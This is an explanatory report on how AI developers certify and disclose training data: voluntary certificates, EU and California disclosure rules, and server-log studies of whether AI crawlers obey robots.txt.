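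Bria has continued to promote its data as fully licensed. PetaPixel's *Ethical AI Image Generator Bria Releases Next-Gen Model* (2025) includes the company's post on the release of a new image generator in June 2025, which answered the question of whether the training data was licensed with "YES. Every. Single. Image." In January 2026, Bria's *EU AI Act* (2026), a set of compliance documents, listed no dependencies for its Bria 3.2 model and stated that all the company's models were trained only on fully licensed data.

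By August the wording was narrower. Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports 479 million licensed images, but it also lists two components in Bria 3.2 that the company did not train. One is T5, a text encoder from Google that learned from a collection derived from Common Crawl. The newer FIBO models use an autoencoder from Alibaba and a text encoder from the AI company Hugging Face, which trained it on 11.2 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of web pages, computer code and other text. Bria "makes no representation as to" the provenance of the data behind these components, and it now limits its promise to the model weights that it trains itself. It says that it built its models from scratch rather than modifying anyone else's, and that it is listing the borrowed parts voluntarily.

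Every image may be licensed, but a model that uses T5 to process users' requests does not appear to meet Fairly Trained's rule on outside models, because T5 was trained on web pages from Common Crawl, whose owners did not give permission for training. This does not explain Bria's absence from the roster. Fairly Trained certified the company in January 2024, about 17 months before Bria 3.2 came out, and the models it reviewed then may have had different components. Bria has urged US policymakers to establish certification programs for models trained on licensed content.

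The borrowed parts also end up in other companies' products. Getty Images sells its own image generator to customers who want licensed data, and the company's *Summary of Training Content* lists FIBO Lite, one of Bria's models, as a dependency. A Getty customer who wants to know what the product learned from has to trace it from Getty to Bria and then from Bria to Hugging Face. A reviewer of documents could do the same, but only because Bria listed the components.

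### Whether a record label can consent for a singer

Fairly Trained treats a licence from a record label or stock-image library as consent, provided the label or library has obtained rights from the creators. Some of its first certificates depended on this rule. According to Digital Watch's *Fairly trained introduces certification program to address ethical AI model practice*, LifeScore, a certified music company, licenses work from all the major record labels, and Bria's sources include Getty.

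Musicians and their labels agree that AI developers need permission but disagree about who can give it. Complete Music Update's *What is OK in the world of music AI* (2024) reports a dispute over how far labels and music publishers can license the works they own without the specific consent of artists and songwriters. A developer with licences from every label may therefore have the consent of few of the artists.

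A hypothetical singer signed her recordings over to a label in 1998. Her contract could not have mentioned generative AI, but if it transferred all the rights, the label can sell a training licence today without asking her, and a model trained on those recordings can be certified. If a developer had instead scraped the demos she posted on her own website, the model would be ineligible. She agreed to neither use, and the difference for her is that the label may owe her a share of the licence fee.

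Even creators who are asked for permission may want to set conditions on it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* predicts that developers will prefer access to whole catalogues, while artists will push for permission that they can limit to particular projects or later revoke. Revoking permission is difficult once a model has been trained on a song, because the developer cannot simply delete that song's influence from the weights.

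Fairly Trained answers that it meant the certificate to distinguish companies that license data from companies that scrape it and claim fair use, not to settle the question. It acknowledges that creators disagree about whether an intermediary can consent for them. It checks for consent but not for payment or credit because, it says, a rights holder whose permission a developer needs can ask for both in return. At its launch it planned to deal with opt-in and opt-out in later certificates, but in December 2025 the Licensed Model certification was still the only one on its roster.

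That answer is fair but limited, and the name "Licensed Model" is accurate. The home page is less precise. It says that visitors deserve to know which companies care about "creator consent", and then that Fairly Trained certifies companies that use no copyrighted work without a licence. A visitor could easily conclude that a licence is the same as the creator's consent. The argument about bargaining also works best for whoever holds the rights, which in the singer's case is the label.

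Universal Music Group and the Association of American Publishers, whose members own large catalogues, backed the scheme from the start. Groups that represent creators have since joined them, including the Authors Guild and the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, so some creators' representatives evidently think a licence from an intermediary is better than none. SAG-AFTRA also has a stricter approach, in which it publicly recognises AI companies that agree to get performers' informed consent, pay them and give them control over how their voices are used. One of these is Ethovox, which is owned and run by voice actors and is building a general voice model.

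### Comparing the music with a database

BMAT identifies music, for example on the radio, so that rights organisations know whom to pay. In May 2024 BMAT and Voice-Swap, a voice-cloning business, announced a certificate for AI companies. Under their plan, BMAT compares a company's training data with its database of 180 million audio fingerprints, which are compact summaries of how recordings sound that software can search quickly (BMAT, *Partnering with Voice-Swap to establish a certification program*, 2024). The company has to give BMAT access through an API, a direct link between the two firms' software (McGlynn, *Voice-Swap and BMAT Forge Partnership to Verify Datasets in AI Music Models*, 2024).

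This is the only scheme here in which the checker examines the training data itself. If a company claimed to use only its own recordings but its data included chart hits, BMAT would probably find them. Somebody would then have to look for a licence, since a fingerprint identifies a recording but contains no information about permission.

A clean result is harder to interpret. Many amateur recordings are probably missing from the database. A fingerprint also identifies only one recording of a song, so a new cover of a protected song could pass. BMAT's *What to do when AI crashes into your party* (2024) says that fingerprinting copes well with noise and remixing but struggles to identify the songs that contributed to AI-generated music. A developer could therefore train a new model on the output of one that learned from pirated hits, and show BMAT a data set with few or no matches. BMAT also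 sees only the files that the developer connects, so it cannot tell whether the model also learned from other files.

BMAT claims more in its marketing than its method can support. One version of its page for AI companies offers to reassure customers that a model used "no copyrighted material". The announcement promised only that there would be no *unauthorised* copyrighted recordings. That claim is more sensible, because a recording that a singer has licensed to Voice-Swap is still copyrighted.

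It is doubtful whether the certificate is still in operation. Voice-Swap came up with the idea and was the only certified company when the scheme was announced. Details of how others could apply were to follow. In July 2024 BMAT described a "certification program" on its page for AI companies. By August 2026 it had changed the phrase to "solution", and Voice-Swap was still the only certified company named there. BMAT still sells the check itself, so a developer could commission one and show its customers the result.

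### A music mark in Ireland and a voice registry in Japan

AI:OK is a Dublin City University project to put a trustmark on ethical AI music products. Its founder, Martin Clancy, launched it in June 2024 with money from the Irish government's enterprise agency. Complete Music Update reported that an advisory council from the music industry would work out the criteria, but doubted whether labels and artists would agree on consent. Record of the Day's *AI:OK Brings the Music Industry Together* lists the streaming service Deezer, several American industry bodies and Fairly Trained among the project's supporters.

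The trustmark was still being developed a year later. Insight Centre's *‘BOLD IRISH INITIATIVE’ TO INFORM MUSIC LOVERS AND PROTECT ARTISTS* (2025) announced the launch of a course on AI for artists and asked the public to help shape the mark's next phase, but named no product that had earned it. Gleanmark's *AI:OK Trademark* lists the university's American trademark application as pending, with its latest activity in March 2026. Until AI:OK publishes its criteria and a list of approved products, buyers have no basis for relying on the mark.

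AILAS, a nonprofit in Japan, is in operation and certifies something much narrower. It issues an ID for a cloned voice to confirm that the voice's owner knew about the clone and agreed to it on stated terms. Japanese performers particularly need this. *音声生成 AI が生み出す“声”の新たな価値* (田邉, 2025), a report from the Daiwa Institute of Research, explains that no Japanese law expressly protects a person's voice, and that copyright seldom applies because a voice is not usually a creative work in itself.

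In September 2025 the American voice-AI company ElevenLabs (2025) announced that it would show AILAS IDs in its voice library and link them to the registry, where users can find the conditions of use. More than 3,700 Japanese voice actors and other actors were eligible, and the company expected up to 20 percent of them, about 740 people, to register in the first year. In November AILAS also gave ElevenLabs a label for the business as a whole, which 田邉 describes as third-party proof intended to support trust in the Japanese market.

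The ID avoids the trouble with intermediaries because the person whose voice it covers gives the consent herself. It is also easy to challenge, because an actor who finds a false ID under her name knows at once that it is false, whereas an illustrator has no way of knowing that her drawings were in a data set that supposedly excluded them. But the ID covers only one voice. To clone it, a company generally needs a speech model that has already learned from many other speakers, and an actor's consent to her own clone does not show that those speakers consented.

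### Certificates for how a company is run

Business customers may see certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 more often than any others. This international standard, published in 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage its work on AI. The company has to assess the risks of its systems, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. ISO writes the standard, and independent firms certify companies against it. Auditors of management systems normally visit the company, interview staff and sample its records, then return every year. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the auditing firms themselves, and Japan adopted it in August 2026 as 日本規格協会's *AI マネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項* (2026).

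These auditors see far more of a company than Fairly Trained's reviewers do, but their standard calls for procedures for acquiring data and documenting its origin, and does not require licences. A developer could record that it copied a billion web pages, assess the legal risk, have a manager approve the decision and still meet the standard. In Japan, 新保's *AI 規正論 2.0* distinguishes certificates for management systems from certificates for products and proposes combining them. For now, a customer can learn about a company's procedures from an ISO 42001 badge, but very little about a particular model.

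Vendors often show the badge on the same web page as promises about responsible data, and a hurried buyer may take the badge as proof of the promises. Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025 and agreed to a settlement over pirated books later that year. The company had downloaded the books before the standard existed, so the settlement doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake. They certified how the company managed AI at the time of their visit, not where its older training data came from.

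Other ethical-AI labels have even less to do with where training data came from. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford University that rates working conditions, has an AI certificate that covers the pay and treatment of workers such as data labelers. The certificate in ABC UK's *ABC, AAM partner to advance trust in AI across global media* is for media and advertising companies that want to show they use AI responsibly. In July 2026 the global music industry introduced "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" labels for individual tracks, which ARIA (2026), the Australian record companies' association, welcomed as a way to tell fans how a song was made. Those labels describe the use of AI in the recording, so a song from a fully licensed generator could carry the same label as a song from one trained on pirated music.

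## Disclosures that laws and official codes ask of developers

Fairly Trained's certification is voluntary, but some governments now require disclosure. The EU's AI Act has required developers to publish summaries of their training data since August 2025, and a similar California law took effect in January 2026. Japan's government added a voluntary code in August 2026. Neither the EU nor the California law requires developers to publish a list of works that an illustrator could search for her own drawings.

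### What the EU requires

Under the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots, must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. This includes finding and respecting the opt-outs that copyright owners declare under the text-and-data-mining exception. The companies must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. Developers of free and open-source models have to publish the summary too.

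The duty to publish applies to models released in the EU since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models and may leave gaps that they can justify. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not penalise anyone until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Commission. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement had begun.

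Developers must fill in the form that the Commission published in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). How much they must disclose depends on where the data came from.

| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public collections, such as Common Crawl | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
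| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private collections | Names only if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own crawling | Crawler names, behaviour and dates, the kinds of site visited, and a list of the domains that supplied the most content |
| Users | Whether it trained on chats or on data from its other products, and which products |
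| Output of other models | Names of those models if they are on the market, otherwise a description |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description |

The developer also reports the total amount of data, but only by ticking one of three ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one developer in that range could have 10,000 times as much text as another.

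The AI Office can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and commission evaluations with access to a model's source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. But the Commission says the office will check whether a developer filled in the form properly, not whether the developer used particular works.

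### Reading the form as a photographer

Suppose a photographer has a small portfolio site, sells pictures through a stock library, and has photographs published on a newspaper's site. She wants to know whether an image generator was trained on any of her pictures.

The list of domains is the most promising part of the form. A large developer must name the top 10 percent of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. If it crawled 500,000 domains, it would name 50,000, probably including the newspaper but not her portfolio. A smaller company has to name only 5 percent of its domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer, so it would name 1,000 for the same crawl. Even if she found the newspaper on a list, she would not know whether the crawler had copied her pictures or only the articles around them. The Commission recommends that developers answer owners' questions about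 unlisted domains, but they are free to refuse.

The developer does not have to list the domains of pages that came from Common Crawl, because someone else crawled them. It has to name the collection instead, but only if the collection is "large", meaning more than 3 percent of all the public data of that type used for training. A developer that trained on 40 public image collections of equal size would not have to name any of them, since each would make up 2.5 percent.

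If a stock library sold a photographer's pictures for training, she would learn from the form only that the developer had licensed some images. The Commission asks for so little on the grounds that the rights holders signed the agreements and already know about them. The library does know, but the photographer may not, so the form is least informative about deals in which a middleman gave consent.

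### The copyright chapter and its signatories

The second duty, to have a copyright policy, gives outsiders less to read. Many companies meet it through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act.

Companies that sign the copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs, not to get around paywalls, and to keep their crawlers off sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers on a commercial scale. They must publish information about their crawlers, give rights holders a contact, and act on complaints unless these are plainly unfounded or repeat an earlier one. The code only encourages them to publish a summary of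 their copyright policy.

The robots.txt promise is narrower than it looks. It covers only the formal standard, which doesn't include crawl delays, so a signatory may ignore a delay that a site requests. It also applies only to crawlers that the company runs or has others run for it. The code leaves the use of copies gathered by Common Crawl to ordinary copyright law. Site owners can use their server logs to check some of the promises about crawling, but they can't check any of the other promises.

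The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Bria. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the copyright duty.

### What developers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, more than five months after the duty to publish began, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The four covered SmolLM3 from Hugging Face, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish model Bielik, and Bria 3.2. The paper also scored a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the EU form, though Microsoft had not labelled it as one.

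They split the form into 242 small questions, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. One evaluator marked each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, a second checked the marks, and important questions counted for more. The transparency score averages marks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness score reflects how easily a reader can obtain and understand the document. The first two columns of figures below are transparency scores for individual parts of the form.

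| Model | Public collections | Crawled data | Overall transparency | Overall usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | 100% | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik | 86.9% | 83.8% | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | 96.1% | 100% | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | 3.7% | 0% | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

A developer can get a perfect score on crawled data with a very short answer. If it says it did no crawling, the evaluators drop the follow-up questions so that it doesn't lose marks for questions that don't apply. Bria did well partly because it reported only licensed data and so had little else to fill in. Its document earned an A for usefulness, but a customer could not have learned from it about the borrowed text encoder that Bria disclosed in August. Bria may still have completed the form correctly, since the form asks about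 dependencies only when a company has modified an existing model.

Microsoft's document lost marks for irrelevant answers. The company answered the question about the use of public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bielik's developers referred readers to outside papers for details of their public data.

A news site would learn most from the summaries for SmolLM3 and Apertus. Their developers name and link to public collections, which the site's staff could download and search for their own articles, though they couldn't be certain that the developers had kept those articles after filtering. The form works best for developers that mainly used material anyone could already inspect.

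More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, had found 39 and scored 38 of them (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It thought about 20 more models should have had one. The average grade was about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, so the larger companies' summaries did not raise the standard.

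The lab's comments allow a rough comparison of Anthropic's, Google's and Mistral's summaries:

- *Which model.* Google covers whole families of models in one document, even where it trained them differently. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries, which often differ in important ways.
- *Public collections.* Most developers that report using Common Crawl do not say which of its periodic crawls they used, so a site owner does not know which one to search.
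- *Crawler names.* Mistral gives none, which leaves a site owner unable to block its crawler by name.
- *Domains.* No developer in the lab's review lists the sites it crawled, although the form explicitly requires this.
- *Dates.* Anthropic reports that "some data" was collected up to a given date, without accounting for the rest.

The most important omission from Anthropic's summary is the list of domains it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped Reddit users' comments to train Claude, and the summary would not help anyone judge that allegation. A developer knows where it sent its own crawler, so Grossman's reasoning about unlabelled boxes of apples gives readers some grounds to suspect that the list would be embarrassing.

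The lab reads the Act strictly, and the AI Office may accept less. The lab's grades also don't measure honesty, because an evaluator who has only the document can spot a vague answer but can't tell whether a clear one is true.

A broader study, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, suggests that leading companies were becoming more secretive before the AI Office's powers began. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their data, computing power, models and users. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from changes in the index, since the researchers added indicators on how companies acquire data and scored Alibaba,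 DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems that the public in the state can use, including free ones, if their developers released or substantially modified them since January 2022. According to the text on FindLaw, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether it used synthetic data. There is no official form for the summary. The only exemptions are for certain security, aviation and defence systems.

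Developers must say whether the data includes anything under copyright or is entirely in the public domain. This is less useful to creators than it looks, because copyright covers almost everything that people write or photograph, whether or not they register it. Any developer that used web pages will have to answer that its data includes copyrighted work, so the answer distinguishes only the few developers that used no copyrighted work.

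The legislature replaced an earlier requirement to describe *each* dataset with the high-level summary, so a developer might argue that it can describe all its data together. Conventus Law finds it unclear whether a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. The first disclosures are not much more specific. OpenAI's disclosure groups data across its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI's also names broad groups. A photographer reading either disclosure would learn little more than that the company used public internet material.

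xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing the law against it, arguing that California was compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that the law was too vague. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. He treated the summary as commercial speech, since it helps customers choose between products. The state therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he found the vagueness argument weak because a precise list of topics follows the phrase "high-level summary". He was less sure about free speech, and wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning, though not a likelihood.

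The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remained in force. The court's decision will concern only temporary relief, so the constitutional question could stay open for some time.

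### Japan's voluntary code

The Principles Code that Japan's government issued in August 2026 is voluntary. The draft its Cabinet Office released for comment in December 2025 used a "comply or explain" approach, in which a company that accepts the code either follows each principle or states why it does not. This approach can show the public which companies decline to answer a question, but it cannot make them answer.

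### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers argue that detailed lists would help their rivals. They spend heavily on finding and filtering data, and models built with similar methods can differ because of this work. xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. It has compared its data to the formula for Coca-Cola, while supporters of California's law say it asks only for an "ingredient label" (Swift, 2026, *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*).

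The argument is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. The proportions in which a developer mixes its data, and its methods of filtering, probably matter most to a rival, and neither law requires it to publish the proportions. Naming Wikipedia and the big news sites gives little away, because everyone assumes that a large crawl includes them, but a list of domains might reveal an obscure source that turned out to be very useful. xAI does not seem to have offered the court an example of this kind. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", and California says xAI has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish.

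Lists would also invite lawsuits. Like Company, the Hungarian news operator, did not succeed in its claim about training, partly because it could not show that Google had used its articles. A list of crawled domains might have supplied that evidence. One purpose of the summary, according to the Commission, is to help rights holders "to exercise and enforce their rights". A developer that expects to win on fair use could object that it would have to pay for years of litigation over lawful copying. That cost is real, but the courts can settle whether the copying was lawful only if some rights holders know enough to sue.

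Rights holders think the secrecy already goes too far. In July 2025 a coalition of European groups representing authors, publishers, record companies and others called the Commission's form and code a missed opportunity. In the xAI case, the campaign group CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own trade secrets. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply, which makes it harder to argue that compliance is impossible.

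The Commission suggests that developers voluntarily answer owners who ask about particular domains. This would address much of the concern of both owners and developers. A photographer could find out about her own site, while a rival could not easily assemble a full list by asking about sites in which it has no legitimate interest. Making these answers compulsory would help people like the photographer more than a longer list of large domains would.

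### What a false disclosure risks

A developer that publishes a false EU summary breaks a specific duty, because the Commission requires the information to be accurate, comprehensive and given in good faith. If a developer lies in a blog post, a customer or regulator has to rely on general law about contracts or misleading advertising. Leaving a required answer out of the summary can also bring a penalty. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas one that deceived Fairly Trained would lose its fee and its label.

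AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, and that California's justice department has asked for enforcement funding. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear how a court would count violations when the offence involves a single web page, so the total penalty could be trivial or very large.

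A large fine deters a developer only if it thinks it might be caught. If the company with €10 billion in turnover could save €60 million by hiding a scraped collection, and it expected the maximum fine and no other loss if exposed, disclosing the collection would cost less only if it put the chance of exposure above 20 percent. The AI Office does not intend to look for particular works, so exposure would depend largely on people inside the company. An engineer who knows about the missing collection can report it through the Commission's confidential channel to an authority that, unlike any voluntary certifier, has the power to demand the company's records. The photographer can also send complaints, but the Act gives her no damages for a false summary, so she would still have to sue for copyright infringement to be paid anything.

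## What server logs show about crawlers and their promises

Site owners can check the promise to obey robots.txt better than most promises in the EU's copyright code, because their server logs record every crawler visit. University researchers and companies that sell protection against bots have used these logs to compare what crawlers do with what their operators promise. In these measurements, the best-known training crawlers mostly stayed out of sites that disallowed them. Page fetchers have a worse record, and some of their operators now openly claim an exemption from robots.txt.

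### Reading a log

Each entry in a log records the time of a request, the internet address of the computer that sent it, the page it asked for and the "user agent", which is the name the visiting program gives itself. Suppose a site has closed itself entirely to GPTBot and its owner finds these invented entries:

```
10:02:11  192.0.2.14     /robots.txt      GPTBot
10:02:13  192.0.2.14     /archive/1998    GPTBot
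10:05:40  198.51.100.7   /archive/1998    GPTBot
10:06:02  203.0.113.30   /archive/1998    Chrome
```

Any crawler may load robots.txt, so the first entry is harmless. The second looks like a broken promise, but any program can call itself GPTBot, so the owner should compare the address with OpenAI's published list of its crawler's addresses. If 192.0.2.14 is on the list and 198.51.100.7 is not, somebody else probably sent the third request under GPTBot's name, which is known as spoofing. The last request may have come from a reader using Chrome or from a scraper posing as one, and the owner cannot tell which from the entry.

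### What the operators say

OpenAI makes its strongest promise about its training crawler, GPTBot, which it says site owners can block to keep their content out of training. It promises the least about its page fetcher, ChatGPT-User, warning that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person started the request.

That warning is fairly recent. Before December 2025, OpenAI's documentation presented its robots.txt instructions as covering its three main bots: GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and the search crawler OAI-SearchBot. The revised text covers only GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Site owners who had relied on the old wording to keep ChatGPT-User out lost that assurance. In a help page for advertisers, OpenAI still says that its "crawlers respect these rules". That may be true if a page fetcher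 doesn't count as a crawler, but few readers of the help page would think of that distinction.

Anthropic makes the broader promise that its training crawler, search crawler and page fetcher all obey robots.txt. It also supports crawl delays "where appropriate" and says its bots won't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep bots out. A separate policy page covers the browsers Claude operates to carry out tasks for users.

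Google and Apple handle training through settings in robots.txt. Google-Extended is listed there like a crawler, but no crawler uses that name. It governs some uses of content by Google's generative models without changing what Google's search crawler, Googlebot, collects, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026). Applebot-Extended does the same for Apple, according to *State of the Bots* (2025), a report from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access.

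| Operator | Training | Fetching a page for a user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot obeys robots.txt | Rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot obeys | Claude-User obeys |
| Google | Honours refusals addressed to Google-Extended | Google-Agent generally ignores the file |
| Perplexity | Names no training crawler; its search crawler, PerplexityBot, obeys | Perplexity-User generally ignores the file |
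| Apple | Honours refusals addressed to Applebot-Extended | Applebot, which also indexes pages for search, obeys |
| ByteDance | No published policy for Bytespider | No published policy |

The entries for Google's and Perplexity's page fetchers come from PPC Land, which reports that Google added Google-Agent to its documentation in March 2026.

The argument for exempting page fetchers from robots.txt is that a person could open the same page in a browser, and nobody expects a browser to check the file. Publishers reply that they have named these fetchers in their files, so their wishes are clear, and that people who get an answer from a chatbot seldom visit the site. TollBit counted 135 page fetches for every visitor that AI applications sent to its publishers in 2025. This is a problem for anyone interested in training data because a company's claim that "we respect robots.txt" can be true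 of its training crawler while its page fetcher loads pages that the owner has closed to it.

### Four versions of one file at Duke University

A log full of visits doesn't show whether robots.txt had any effect on them, since a crawler may stay away for reasons of its own. Researchers can find out by changing the file and watching what happens. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, did this at Duke. They collected logs from 36 of the university's websites in February and March 2025, about 3.9 million requests in all, and identified 130 bots by the names they gave. On one busy site they ran four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, beginning in January:

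- The university's usual file, which closed only three minor addresses, served as the baseline.
- The second version asked every bot to wait 30 seconds between requests.
- The third closed everything except one section that scrapers often visited.
- The fourth closed the whole site.

At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight bots, among them the crawlers of Google and Bing.

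Kim and colleagues gave each bot a compliance score from 0 to 1 for each of the stricter files. For the delay, the score is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. A crawler with gaps of 40, 5, 45 and 40 seconds would score 0.75. For the third file, the score is the share of requests that went to the open section or to robots.txt. For the fourth, only requests for robots.txt count as compliant, so a crawler that requested the file once and then requested nine pages would score 0.1.

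The average compliance score was 0.62 for the 30-second delay, 0.31 for the rule that left a single section open, and 0.26 for the rule that closed the whole site. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter instructions. This is weaker evidence than it looks because bots can easily obey the delay by accident, and many already left 30 seconds between requests under the baseline file. The researchers also measured gaps separately for each address and counted an address that made a single request as fully compliant, so an operator that sent 100 requests in one second from 100 addresses would get a perfect score.

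The AI bots also departed from the general pattern. The group that Kim and colleagues call AI data scrapers, which includes GPTBot and ClaudeBot, did best on the strictest file, scoring 0.77 for the closed site, compared with 0.56 for the delay and 0.35 for the open section. AI assistants, the group that includes ChatGPT-User, scored a perfect 1 on the closed site. The table lists scores for some of the best-known bots beside the promise the researchers recorded for each operator at the time.

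| Bot | Promised to obey? | 30-second delay | One section open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

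ClaudeBot did not visit pages that were off limits, as Anthropic had promised. Its score for the crawl delay was not above the baseline by more than chance would explain, so it probably ignored the request to slow down.

GPTBot made no requests to the site when all of it was closed, but when only one section was open, about 70 percent of its requests went to the closed sections. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise. Google's standard, which other operators often follow, is to reload robots.txt every 24 hours, so a crawler can break a new rule for up to a day because it is still using the old file. This delay would explain the 70 percent only if GPTBot made most of its visits just after the file changed.

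Applebot scored near zero on the closed site, but it may have been following Apple's published policy. Apple tells site owners that if a robots.txt file mentions Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot will follow the rules for Googlebot. Duke's file gave Googlebot its usual access and did not mention Applebot. A site owner who closes a site to everyone but Google may therefore be letting Apple in too.

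ByteDance had not promised to comply, and its crawler, Bytespider, seems to have ignored the restrictions. It visited the permitted section less often after the rule than before. The label for PerplexityBot is disputable, because TollBit reported the same year that Perplexity did claim the bot respected robots.txt.

Spoofing could have made honest crawlers look worse. To estimate its effect, Kim and colleagues looked for bots that sent more than 90 percent of their requests from one network, and treated the few requests from other networks as probable spoofing. They found 18 such bots, including GPTBot and ClaudeBot, but few of these bots' requests were suspect. Only 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 requests were suspect, and 99.76 percent of GPTBot's came from Microsoft's network. GPTBot had too few suspect requests to explain its score of 0.31. However, the university's filters block many impostors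 before they reach the logs, so a site without such filters might see far more.

In each of the two experiments that closed pages, 15 of the 47 bots never loaded robots.txt. Elsewhere in the university's logs, fewer than 40 percent of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week. A new ban may therefore take some time to work, even on bots that would obey it.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl*, an earlier and smaller study published by Enze Liu and colleagues in 2024, had a simpler result. Kim and colleagues report that seven AI bots visited the site in that experiment. Six came from operators that had promised to respect robots.txt, and all six respected it. The seventh, Bytespider, ignored the file, but its operator had made no promise. Together, the two studies suggest that a leading developer's promise is a fairly good guide to how its training crawler treats a site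 that is completely closed to crawlers. However, both studies rely on bots that give their names, and an operator that meant to break its promise would have good reason to hide its bots' names.

### How many sites ask

More recent academic work has mostly measured what site owners write in robots.txt. Those rules limit how much a promise to obey the file is worth. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI bot, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. A developer that respects every ban will therefore lose reputable journalism while still collecting from most misinformation sites.

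Other businesses rarely ask AI crawlers to stay away. When Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites in October 2026, they found that 82 percent named no AI crawler and only 18 blocked a training crawler. They run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, and their sample leaves out publishers, who have much more to lose. Many startups want chatbots to mention them. Even publishers may lose traffic by blocking crawlers. PPC Land describes research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

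### TollBit's bypass rates

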